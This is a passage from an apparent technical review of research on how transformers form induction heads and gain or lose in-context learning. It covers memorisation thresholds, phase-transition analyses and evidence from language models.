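| Below about 94 | Memorises without forming an induction head | Memorising is faster |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Forms an induction head, then memorises | The induction head is faster, but memorising gives a lower loss |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the induction head | The network can't memorise well enough |

Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same kind of network, depending on how long they train it. They see only the lower threshold, where speed matters, if they stop early, and only the upper one, where capacity matters, if they train until nothing changes. The evidence for the upper threshold is weaker, because both estimates extrapolate beyond the runs and a very long delay is hard to distinguish from a limit on capacity.

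*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds a similar order in a model of documents generated from a fixed set of topics. The amount of data needed to learn the in-context solution doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialised solution learns the individual topics, and its remaining error is proportional to the number of topics divided by the number of training tokens, so twice as many topics require twice as much data for the same accuracy. With enough topics, the model learns the in-context solution first, and the specialised solution eventually replaces it. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics.

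### Predicting the outcome from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict which solution a network uses without looking at its weights or circuits. They compare the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor is based on the assumption that every sequence comes from one of the K training tasks. The generalising predictor allows for any task from the distribution those K tasks were drawn from.

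In one of the three experiments, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn. The memorising predictor works out which training urn the balls are coming from, while the generalising predictor counts how often each colour has been drawn so far. The other two experiments use linear regression and a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task.

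Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions. The weights depend on how well each predictor explains the training data and how complex it is:

log odds of memorising = g t^(1−a) ΔL − ln 2 (C_M^b − C_G^b)

Here t is the number of training iterations, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. The constants a, b and g come from fitting the formula to the network's predictions.

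The memorising predictor has to include all K tasks, so it is more complex. Early in training, t is small, the complexity term dominates, and the formula favours the generalising predictor. The lower loss of the memorising predictor counts for more as training continues, and it eventually wins. The switch happens when the two terms are equal:

t = [ln 2 (C_M^b − C_G^b) / (g ΔL)]^(1/(1−a))

Adding tasks increases the difference in complexity and reduces the difference in loss, so the fraction in brackets grows. Because the exponent is greater than 1, the wait before the switch grows faster than the fraction does. If a were one half, for example, doubling the fraction would make the wait four times as long. Networks trained on the urn task followed this pattern, although the last two switches, at the highest numbers of urns, departed from the predicted curve.

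The formula closely matched the networks' predictions, with only three constants fitted to each set of 11 training runs. Across 72 sets with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes, it explained 97% of the variance on average in linear regression and matched the network 92% of the time in the labelling task.

This account covers a wider range of tasks than the theory of Nguyen and Reddy, and it describes the whole shift from one solution to the other. But it takes the two finished predictors as given, so it doesn't explain why a network takes so long to build an induction head or why accuracy then jumps. It also predicts only one outcome for each combination of K and training time, whereas runs near the threshold can end up with different solutions on the same data.

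The two theories often make the same predictions because a more complex solution usually takes longer to learn. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, for instance, wider feedforward networks memorised more. In the formula, this appears as a smaller penalty for complexity, but faster memorising or greater capacity would have the same effect. The gradient experiment of Gibson and colleagues separates speed from complexity. Slowing the induction head doubled the lower threshold without changing either predictor's loss or code length. The formula can fit this result only if its constants are changed, which suggests that it summarises the effects of learning speed without explaining them.

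### The same order without any circuits

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that competing circuits aren't needed to explain why a model generalises first and memorises later. The paper studies kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Kernel machines don't learn internal features, so they can't form induction heads.

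The task is linear regression. Each sequence contains examples of inputs x and outputs y, where y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector, plus some noise. The model has to predict y for a new x. The training data use only a limited set of hidden vectors, so the model does best on those data by working out which vector produced the sequence.

Kernel machines learn simple polynomials of the input before complicated ones. With little data, the machine learns only the average of the hidden vectors. With more, it learns terms of degree three, which are enough to approximate the generalising solution. It can multiply each example's x by its y to get a rough estimate of the hidden vector, then multiply that estimate by the new x to make its prediction. With still more data, it learns higher-degree terms that pull its predictions towards the hidden vectors from training. The error on new tasks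 therefore falls and then rises. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one.

Their theory also predicts that the number of training tasks isn't the only factor, because the higher-degree terms depend on how the set of hidden vectors differs from a normal distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed some of these differences without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorise.

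This shows that a model can generalise and then lose the ability without having two competing circuits. But it doesn't explain the sudden jump, and it comes from a regression task that simple polynomials can approximate. Finding the one matching item among 100 may be harder to approximate. Gibson and colleagues' gradient experiment also shows that the speed of a particular circuit matters in a transformer, at least on Markov chains.

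### How the ability fades

A network can also lose the ability to use the context in a labelling task where the context is always enough to find the answer. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on the handwritten characters used by Chan and colleagues, with three examples of the query's class in every sequence. Most runs lasted for 50 million iterations. Accuracy on the test of in-context learning rose to a peak and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memory test increased. The earlier study by Chan and colleagues had stopped before the peak, because its runs were only a hundredth as long.

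The training loss gives no warning of this, so a researcher who monitored only the loss would conclude that the network was still improving.

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak accuracy | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Longer vectors inside the network | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
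| Class frequencies with α = 1 | Reached much later | Slower |
| Class frequencies with α = 2 | The ability never appeared | None |

The researchers suspected that the two solutions compete for space in the network's vectors. To check whether longer vectors make in-context learning easier, they trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two solutions. Longer vectors consistently helped memorising but not in-context learning. This fits with competition for space, although the evidence is indirect.

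The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a suitable penalty, the ability lasted until the end of training. Penalising only the weights in the feedforward networks or only those in the image-processing layers also helped, but penalising only those in the attention layers did not. Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than memorising does.

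### Slow memorising and weight decay

Reddy's simulations, in which memorising almost stops once the induction head has formed, didn't show this decline.

Nguyen and Reddy found that the ability can fade in their one-layer network, but only when they penalised large weights in the attention head more heavily than in the feedforward network. After the jump, the loss in their simplified model is approximately

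loss ≈ c₃ e^(−w) + λw²/2

where w is how strongly the retrieved label affects the prediction, and λ is the size of the penalty. The quantity c₃ starts at about 1 and falls towards zero as the network memorises. Without a penalty, w keeps growing, ever more slowly, and the ability lasts. With one, w settles where the benefit of increasing it equals the cost:

w e^w = c₃/λ

The following values are for λ = 0.001, assuming that the network has memorised all items equally well:

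| Probability of the right label from memory alone | Score from memory | w |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.2 |
| 91% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.6 |

When w is 5.2, the gradients for memorising are more than 90 times weaker than they would be without the attention head, but they aren't zero, so the network keeps memorising very slowly. As it does, the attention head has less effect on the loss, and the penalty reduces w. Accuracy on new items can fall well before w reaches zero, because the feedforward network also gives each new item a score that is unrelated to the right label and may be larger than w.

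The theory also relates the losses on the two tests. On the in-context test, the context contains a match and the loss is about e^(−w). On the memory test, there is no match, but the head still retrieves a label, which is wrong about half the time, so the loss is about w/2. The memory loss should therefore be minus one half of the natural logarithm of the in-context loss, as long as the in-context loss is small. Runs of the original one-layer transformer followed this relationship closely.

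The theory only partly explains the effect of weight decay in the larger networks of Singh and colleagues. Penalising the feedforward networks preserved the ability to use context, as would be expected from the theory, because the penalty makes memorising harder. But the ability also faded without any penalty, which doesn't happen in the simplified model. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a single penalty on a large network affects many circuits in ways that are hard to separate, but this can't explain why the ability faded in runs without a penalty.

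### Two strategies that share a layer

In their 2025 paper on "strategy coopetition" (cooperation between competitors), Singh and colleagues reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers. The training data had 12,800 classes, each with its own label that stayed fixed throughout training. Each sequence contained two examples, one of them from the query's class.

They found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning isn't ordinary memorising. Suppose that owls were always BLUE in training, and the network now receives

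fox BLUE, elm RED, owl ?

The trained network answers BLUE, even though the context contains no owl and gives BLUE as the fox's label. If neither label in the context is BLUE, it almost always fails. When the right label was in the context, the network at the end of training preferred it to the other label there 98.7% of the time. When the right label was absent, the network chose it from all 12,800 labels only 0.08% of the time.

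Singh and colleagues describe a strategy they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network has stored which label belongs to each class, but it uses this knowledge to find the label in the context and copy it. Ordinary memory tests don't detect this strategy because they usually leave the correct label out of the context.

A direct comparison of the two strategies swapped the labels of two familiar classes in the context. A network that follows the examples gives the swapped label, while one that relies on stored associations gives the original. At first, the network mostly followed the examples. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the network relied mainly on stored associations.

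The network made this change almost entirely in its first layer. During the in-context phase, the labels in the first layer attended to the item before them, as in an induction head. Later they attended to themselves. In both phases, the second layer found the relevant label and copied it. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, and this hardly changed how those versions behaved after the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the network kept the strategy it had at that point.

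This is a problem for the assumption that memorising and in-context learning use independent circuits. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, memorising can only delay in-context learning, but here the competing strategy also helps it. The network learned to use the context much sooner with fixed labels, which allow both strategies, than with the changing labels of the clamping experiments described earlier. In those experiments, the second layer that helped the network leave its plateau came from the competing strategy.

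Whether the context-constrained strategy helps a network learn to use the context depends on timing. In one experiment, networks trained first on data that allowed only this strategy, then on ordinary data. Networks that switched early learned to use the context but later lost the ability, while those that switched after the strategy had fully formed never learned to.

Nguyen and Reddy's assumption may still be a good approximation for their own network, where memorising happens in a feedforward network that the attention head doesn't depend on. Its predictions matched that network's behaviour well. In the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, the two mechanisms are less clearly separated, because the final memorising circuit and the induction head both use previous-token attention in the first layer.

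### When the ability lasts

Singh and colleagues extended their earlier toy model to include both strategies. Each one is a product of three vectors, and two of the three are shared:

loss = (error of abc + μ) × (error of dbc) + penalty for having both a and d

The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and d for its role in the other strategy. Since d has 160 entries and a only 20, a is faster to learn. If μ is greater than zero, the loss reaches zero only when the model has learned d and no longer uses a, so the model first acquires in-context learning and then loses it. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, so the model keeps in-context learning, which it learns faster.

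In the character task, μ could represent the difficulty of matching two different drawings of the same character. Each label always looks the same, so a strategy that matches the query directly with a label avoids this difficulty. Singh and colleagues tested this by using the same drawing for the query and its matching example. The ability then lasted throughout training in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

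This may also explain why the ability didn't fade in the simpler tasks unless there was a penalty on the weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the query is an exact copy of an item in the context. In Reddy's, two items of the same class have a dot product of about 0.99 by default. The context therefore gives a nearly perfect match in both tasks, so replacing the induction head would bring little improvement. The optimiser may also matter. Both studies used stochastic gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradient, while the networks that lost the ability without a penalty were trained with Adam, which can keep taking sizeable steps when the gradient is small. Training for much longer on a version of Reddy's task with more variation within classes, once with each optimiser, would show which difference matters.

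## Is the jump a phase transition in the strict sense?

Researchers often call a jump like the one in Reddy's networks a phase transition. Some mean only that the loss falls steeply during training. Others mean that the best solution changes discontinuously as the amount of training data grows, which is closer to what the term means in physics. A sceptic could argue that progress is gradual and only looks sudden because of how the network is scored. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

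### Jumps and gradual changes in physics

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is whatever the experimenter changes, such as the temperature. The order parameter is a number that distinguishes the phases, such as the density of water or the magnetisation of iron.

In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at 100°C, its density falls more than a thousandfold, with no stable density in between. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero, starting at a definite point. Iron has no magnetisation of its own above about 770°C, but becomes increasingly magnetised as it cools below that temperature.

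Two landscapes show the difference. In each, the system settles at the lowest point, m is the order parameter, and the control parameter changes r. A second-order transition looks like this:

height = r m²/2 + m⁴/4

While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. When r falls below zero, m = 0 becomes the top of a hump, and the lowest point moves smoothly away to √(−r) or −√(−r). It is at ±0.1 when r = −0.01 and ±0.5 when r = −0.25.

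A first-order transition needs two kinds of valley:

height = r m²/2 − m⁴ + m⁶

As r falls, a new valley forms away from zero while the one at zero still exists. The two are equally deep at r = 0.5, and the lowest point then jumps from 0 to 0.71 (or −0.71).

Strictly, such a jump exists only in an infinitely large system. In a finite one, both valleys have some probability, and the ratio between them depends on the size of the system. If the valleys' heights differ by 0.01 and the size factor is 10, the deeper valley is only 1.1 times as likely as the other. With a size factor of 750, it is about 1,800 times as likely. Physicists call a fast change without such a special point a crossover.

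### A network that learns to copy the previous token

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, looked for a strict phase transition in the first step of an induction head. Their network has one attention layer with one head. It reads 25 random tokens from a vocabulary of five and must output the previous token at every position (at the first position, the last token of the sequence). The control parameter is P, the number of training sequences.

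The theory is Bayesian and doesn't follow the course of training. It assumes that small weights are more probable than large ones, then calculates how probable each attention pattern is given the training data. A pattern is more probable if it fits the data well and can be produced with small weights, and fit matters more as the amount of data grows.

An attention pattern for 25 tokens contains 625 numbers. Since all positions play the same role in the task, Lavie and colleagues assume that only two quantities, the order parameters, matter: the strength of even attention to all tokens and the strength of attention to the previous token.

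With softmax, the attention weights sum to 1, so more copying makes attention less even, leaving only one order parameter. Its landscape has two minima, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. This is because the penalty on the weights grows with the square of the previous token's lead in score, while softmax increases that token's share of the attention slowly at first and then faster. Raising the lead from 0 to 0.5 increases the share only from 4% to 6%, but raising it from 3 to 3.5 increases it from 46% to 58%. A small lead therefore adds little copying relative to its penalty, while a larger one can add enough to outweigh it.

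At about 300 training sequences, the valley with strong copying becomes the deeper one and the loss drops abruptly. This is a first-order transition, but copying is still imperfect just after it. If the theory's two constants for the scale of the weights are both 1, which fits the thresholds reported for linear attention, the formula puts the jump near 280 sequences. At this predicted jump, the previous token's share of the attention rises from about 6% to about 19%, and it keeps rising as P grows.

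Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly, so the attention weights can all be zero. For small attention weights, both the benefit and the cost now grow with the square of the weights. Once there is enough data for the benefit to outweigh the cost, the best solution moves smoothly away from zero, which makes this a second-order transition. It leads only to even attention. Copying comes later:

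| Training sequences | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hardly any use of the context | Even attention to all tokens |
| 100 | Even attention to all tokens | Even attention to all tokens |
| 300 | Copying begins to appear | Copying appears and the loss drops abruptly |
| 800 | Clear copying | Clear copying |

The theory predicts that copying in linear attention grows quickly at about 322 sequences, but this is a crossover, not a second transition. Linear attention works equally well if all its weights change sign, because the output weights can reverse the sign again. At the first transition, the network takes one of the two signs. From then on, the even attention also shifts the copying strength slightly away from zero, so copying is already nonzero before it starts to grow quickly.

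### Do trained networks follow the theory?

Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes with Adam. They then continued from those solutions with a sampling method that adds random noise to gradient descent. If run for long enough, this method samples weights with the probabilities given by the Bayesian theory. The order parameters measured with both methods closely matched the predictions.

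The experiments also varied the sequence length, S, and the number of possible tokens. The theory predicts that softmax attention needs a number of training sequences roughly proportional to S(ln S)², and the drop in loss followed the predicted boundary. This is better evidence than a match at a single threshold. The position of the first transition in linear attention is less clear. The theory puts it at 23 sequences, but the paper reports an experimental value of about 100 in one place and about 20 in another.

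The two checks are less independent than they look, because the sampling started from the Adam solutions. A sampler can stay in one valley for a very long time, even though in principle its starting point doesn't matter. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues left these out of the Adam results. They selected runs by loss, not by agreement with the theory, but the results still describe the best solution better than they describe a typical run. With softmax, all runs reached the best solution, which is a little surprising for a first-order transition, because the old valley can still trap a network after the new one has become deeper.

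The task is also much narrower than Reddy's. The network is given the right answer at every position, the tokens are independent of each other, and copying the previous token is only the first step of an induction head. In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, the loss still dropped suddenly when the whole first layer was perfect from the start, so a phase transition in that layer can't fully explain the jump. Lavie and colleagues suggest studying a two-layer network next, to see whether the type of transition changes.

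Most importantly, their horizontal axis is dataset size. Each point comes from networks trained to the end on a different amount of data, whereas Reddy's curve follows one network through training.

### Sudden drops over time without softmax

Linear attention can learn suddenly during training, even if it changes less abruptly as the amount of data grows. Lavie and colleagues predict less sharp behaviour in linear transformers, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, found sudden drops in loss during training without any softmax.

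Their task is linear regression, as in the study of kernel machines by Turnbull and Simon, but the hidden vector that links x to y is new in every sequence. In one version of the network, a single matrix does the work of the query and key matrices. Its output depends on the product of this matrix and a value weight, so the two have to grow together, like a and b in the earlier product model. If all directions of x are equally variable, the network's prediction is the right kind of estimate multiplied by a factor that follows an S-shaped curve. With four entries in x, 31 example pairs and starting weights of size w₀, the factor is

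e^(4t) / (1.16(e^(4t) − 1) + 2/w₀²)

where t is time in units set by the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01, it reaches half its final value at t = 2.4, and for w₀ = 0.0001 at t = 4.7. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 1.1 units in both cases. The curve is smooth, so the network passes through every intermediate stage. But the smaller the starting weights, the smaller the share of training that the rise takes up, and in the limit of infinitely small weights it would look like a step. The steep drop over time thus has a limit of its own in which it becomes discontinuous, and that limit has nothing to do with the amount of data.

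The other version, which is closer to real transformers, has separate query and key matrices, and its loss falls in several steps. When each head can handle only one direction of x, the network learns the directions one at a time, starting with the most variable. With four directions, there are 16 points where the gradient is zero, one for each possible set of learned directions, and training passes near five of them. Learning a direction takes time proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the variance of x in that direction, so the later plateaus were longer in an experiment with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* also finds learning in stages that depend on how variable the directions are.

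Zhang and colleagues then put the softmax back. During training, the loss still dropped once with one combined matrix and several times with separate matrices, so the number of drops depended on how the network represents its weights, and adding softmax didn't change it. In linear attention, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell exponentially from the start.

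### Training time and dataset size are different axes

The two sets of results are compatible because they address different questions. Lavie and colleagues study which solution is best for a given amount of data, while Zhang and colleagues study how long gradient descent takes to reach a solution. The prediction of gentler learning in linear transformers holds for the first question but doesn't carry over to training time.

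Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, show that transitions during training can differ from those in the Bayesian theory. Their small network has to compress six features into two dimensions, and its solutions look like regular polygons. In the Bayesian calculation, a hexagon replaces a pentagon as the most probable solution at about 600 training examples, and sampling confirmed this. However, they never saw a network make this change during training. They suggest that most changes during training have a counterpart in the Bayesian theory, though not the other way round.

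Training may also fail to find a better solution when one exists. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a single softmax attention layer that can attend to tokens either by their position or by their content. With little data, attending by position gives the lowest training loss, but above a threshold amount of data, attending by content does. This change is a phase transition in the strict sense in the limit where the dimension of the token vectors and the number of examples both go to infinity. In the experiments, however, gradient descent had to start close to the best solution to reach it reliably. From random weights, training could end at either solution or get stuck at another.

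A network can still pass through the same solutions in the same order as either training time or the amount of data increases. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict tokens that depend on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. All the heads first attended to the most important group, and individual heads moved on to the others only later. With less training data, the networks completed fewer of these stages. At 600 samples, for example, they gave very little attention to the least important group.

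For the jump in Reddy's task, the clearest answer comes from the theory of Muşat and colleagues, which uses the average gradient over all possible data. This is equivalent to having unlimited data from the start, so throughout training the induction head is a better solution than guessing, and the best solution never changes. The loss still plateaus and then collapses, so a phase transition in the amount of data is not needed to explain the drop over time.

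The long wait doesn't prove that there is a phase transition either. Lavie and colleagues point out that formulas for the waiting time, like those of Muşat and colleagues, can't distinguish a true phase transition from a crossover.

Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, while the order parameter fluctuates more and more before a second-order transition. Their argument applies to networks trained on increasing amounts of data. During a single training run, a warning sign can appear even with softmax, such as the steady early growth of matching strength in the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues.

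### Is the jump an artefact of the metric?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) question a different kind of sudden jump, in which some abilities seem to appear abruptly as language models get larger. They argue that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring creates the jump.

Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer, and the score counts only answers with every digit right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 98% it scores 90%. Steady progress on single digits therefore produces a late, steep rise in the score.

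Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well GPT-3 models of different sizes did arithmetic. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that checks only whether the right option has the highest probability. The team also produced a jump on purpose by training transformers of different sizes on handwritten characters and giving credit only when several in a row were correct.

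The objection doesn't explain away the jump in Reddy's task. The network predicts a single label, so the score isn't a product of several probabilities. The cross-entropy loss, which Schaeffer and colleagues assume falls smoothly with model size, itself drops suddenly during training, both in Reddy's formula and in the networks of Varre and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out real jumps in language models.

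The sudden change isn't limited to the loss, since Reddy's attention measures also rise steeply at the jump. A more careful version of the objection would treat the loss as just another metric, because it depends very nonlinearly on the network's parameters, and some of those parameters grow steadily while the loss is flat. But their growth speeds up as well. In the equations of Nguyen and Reddy, for example, the matching strength grows mostly near the end of the wait.

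Progress can still look even on a suitable scale. In the two-factor model, the logarithm of the product ab rises along a nearly straight line throughout the plateau, so a researcher who knew to measure that product could extend the line and estimate when the loss would drop. The drop is still real, because the network's predictions change within a short time.

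## Does the account hold in language models?

Reddy's networks read 17 tokens of artificial data and have one head per layer. A language model reads ordinary text, can have more than a thousand heads, and learns many other things at the same time. The first evidence that induction heads also form suddenly in language models came before Reddy's paper, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. The smallest had a single attention layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

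### The jump in language models

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A model that uses the context well should predict later tokens better. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, somewhat earlier in the small models, and then hardly changed. In the large models, the rise came only 1% or 2% of the way through training.

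Induction heads appeared in the same window. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues showed the models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, they measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, which they call the prefix-matching score.

The predictions changed in the way an induction head would change them. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at predicting the rest of "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. The overall loss shows only a small bump, since copying helps with only some of the tokens in ordinary text.

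The training data don't seem to trigger the jump in induction scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates which training samples contribute most to induction heads, and finds them spread evenly over training. Influential samples from before, during or after the jump all worked better than random ones when placed in a 100-step window during the jump. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in that window masked. This fits the small-model account, in which steady progress leads to a sudden drop in loss without any change in the data.

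The timing is weaker evidence in the large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model but only about 15 of each large one, mostly at training steps that doubled each time, so they could not see how sharp the jump was. They also suggest another explanation, that the models may learn at this point how to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

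Some attention patterns form separately. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks, in which heads direct much of their attention to the first token. In models with about a billion weights trained on the same collection of text, one pattern formed after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other. The patterns also differed in how they formed, one gradually and the other in a sharp jump.

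### Moving the jump and removing heads

Changing the model and checking whether the jump moves is a better test than comparing the timing of two curves. Olsson and colleagues changed how attention heads compute their keys:

new key of token j = s × (key of token j) + (1 − s) × (key of token j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. In a sequence like "owl BLUE, elm GREEN, owl", BLUE's key can now contain the "owl" before it, so a single layer can find BLUE. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly did. Two-layer models with the change developed it earlier than usual. This agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, where supplying the whole first layer sped up learning but did not remove the jump.

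Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from the small models. In those without feedforward networks, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Feedforward networks make such results harder to interpret, because they can interact with the heads. The large models were not part of this test, and the team graded its own evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward networks | Large models |
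|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They add that the case is stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training. The difference in loss stays near 0.4 after the jump, but the mechanisms behind it could change.

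### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length largely determine when the jump comes. They trained two-layer GPT-2-style models with 50 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (here the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context length C from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also trained larger models with up to 350 million weights and analysed six existing Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion.

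For each model, they recorded when the best head's prefix-matching score began to rise steeply. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. For the other 35 models, the number of updates before the rise was approximately

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, and three runs with these settings took about 3,200 on average. When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, all the models above 350 million weights were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, so the exponents for B and C come from smaller models.

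The predicted and observed numbers of training tokens correlate at r = 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, and both the prediction and the observation contain the known factor B × C. That factor alone ranges from about 500 to 2 million. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues predicted the number of updates for models they had left out of the fit. The formula still did well, explaining between 77% and 93% of the variance.

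Runs with the same settings also differed little. Across six settings with three seeds each, the standard deviation was between about 2% and 16%. The one-layer networks of Nguyen and Reddy, by contrast, had a long tail of slow runs. A language model has many heads, and Aoyama and colleagues measured only the best one, so one fast head may be enough to prevent a slow run. But three seeds per setting are too few to reveal a long tail.

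### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

In the small classification tasks, burstiness favours the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues split the corresponding property of text into two. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the context. Reliability is how often the same token follows as before. In the sequence

fox owl elm fox owl pig

two of the six tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 33%. Owl follows fox both times, but pig follows the second owl instead of elm, so the reliability is 50%.

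They generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, adjusted the two properties, and trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens. Induction heads formed only when both values were high enough. The fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 89% when the frequency is 1%, about 37% when it is 10%, and about 20% when it is 50%. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 90%, but not when the frequency was 90% and the reliability 10%, although both kinds of text contain the same number of repeated pairs.

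The experiment shows that both properties matter, but its boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In 64-token passages of ordinary web text, frequency is about 17% and reliability about 7%. The formula requires a reliability of about 30%, yet models trained on these passages did form induction heads. The mismatch may arise because the generated text applies the same repetition rates to every token. In real text, names and fixed phrases repeat very reliably while common words don't, and the average doesn't show this difference.

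Aoyama and colleagues also varied the skew of token frequencies in fully artificial data. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the frequencies followed the α = 1 pattern of natural language and the tokens fell into categories with similar continuations. With much more repetition, the heads formed without either property.

### Why a longer context has opposite effects

A longer context delays the jump in small classification tasks, but in language models it reduces the number of updates before induction heads form. Part of this disagreement comes from measuring training in updates. Doubling the context length lowers the number of updates by about 35%, but each update then contains twice as many tokens, so the model trains on about 30% more tokens before the heads form.

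The language model also has more predictions to learn from in each update than the networks in Reddy's task, because its loss covers every position. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of predictions per update and lowers the number of updates by about 23%.

This can't be the whole explanation. Doubling the context length and halving the batch size keeps the number of tokens per update the same, but the formula still predicts about 16% fewer updates. A loss at every position also may not be enough to reverse the effect of context length. In the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, longer sequences still caused longer delays when the loss covered every position, and AdamW only made the delay roughly constant.

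Repetition also differs between web text and Reddy's task. In web text, the share of tokens that have appeared earlier in the passage rises from 17% in passages of 64 tokens to about 53% in passages of 2,048, and the reliability rises from 7% to 17%. A longer context therefore gives an induction head more repeated tokens to use, whereas in Reddy's task with B = 1 it only adds pairs that don't match the query.

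The evidence that repetition makes the jump happen earlier in language models is weak. Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of passages with repeated pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and higher once the rise began. The rise also tended to begin earlier, but this effect was not statistically significant.

Longer contexts probably make retrieval harder in language models too. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this difficulty could outweigh the benefits of longer contexts once additional tokens and repetitions no longer help much. Some of their runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens show signs of this, though they caution that the pattern may not be systematic. If so, the delay that Zucchet and colleagues found in their paired-token task would be one of several effects in language models, and the formula for U would hold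 only until that delay dominates.

### Tasks that need more than copying

Many uses of in-context learning require more than copying. Suppose a language model receives

France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru ?

An induction head can't copy the answer, because Lima doesn't appear in the context. The model has to infer the task from the examples and then use information about Peru that it learned in training. Earlier researchers had found that some attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal values can make the model perform the task without any examples.

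Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

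Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function vector score, and in the rest the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the two scores are correlated, since function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help to represent the task.

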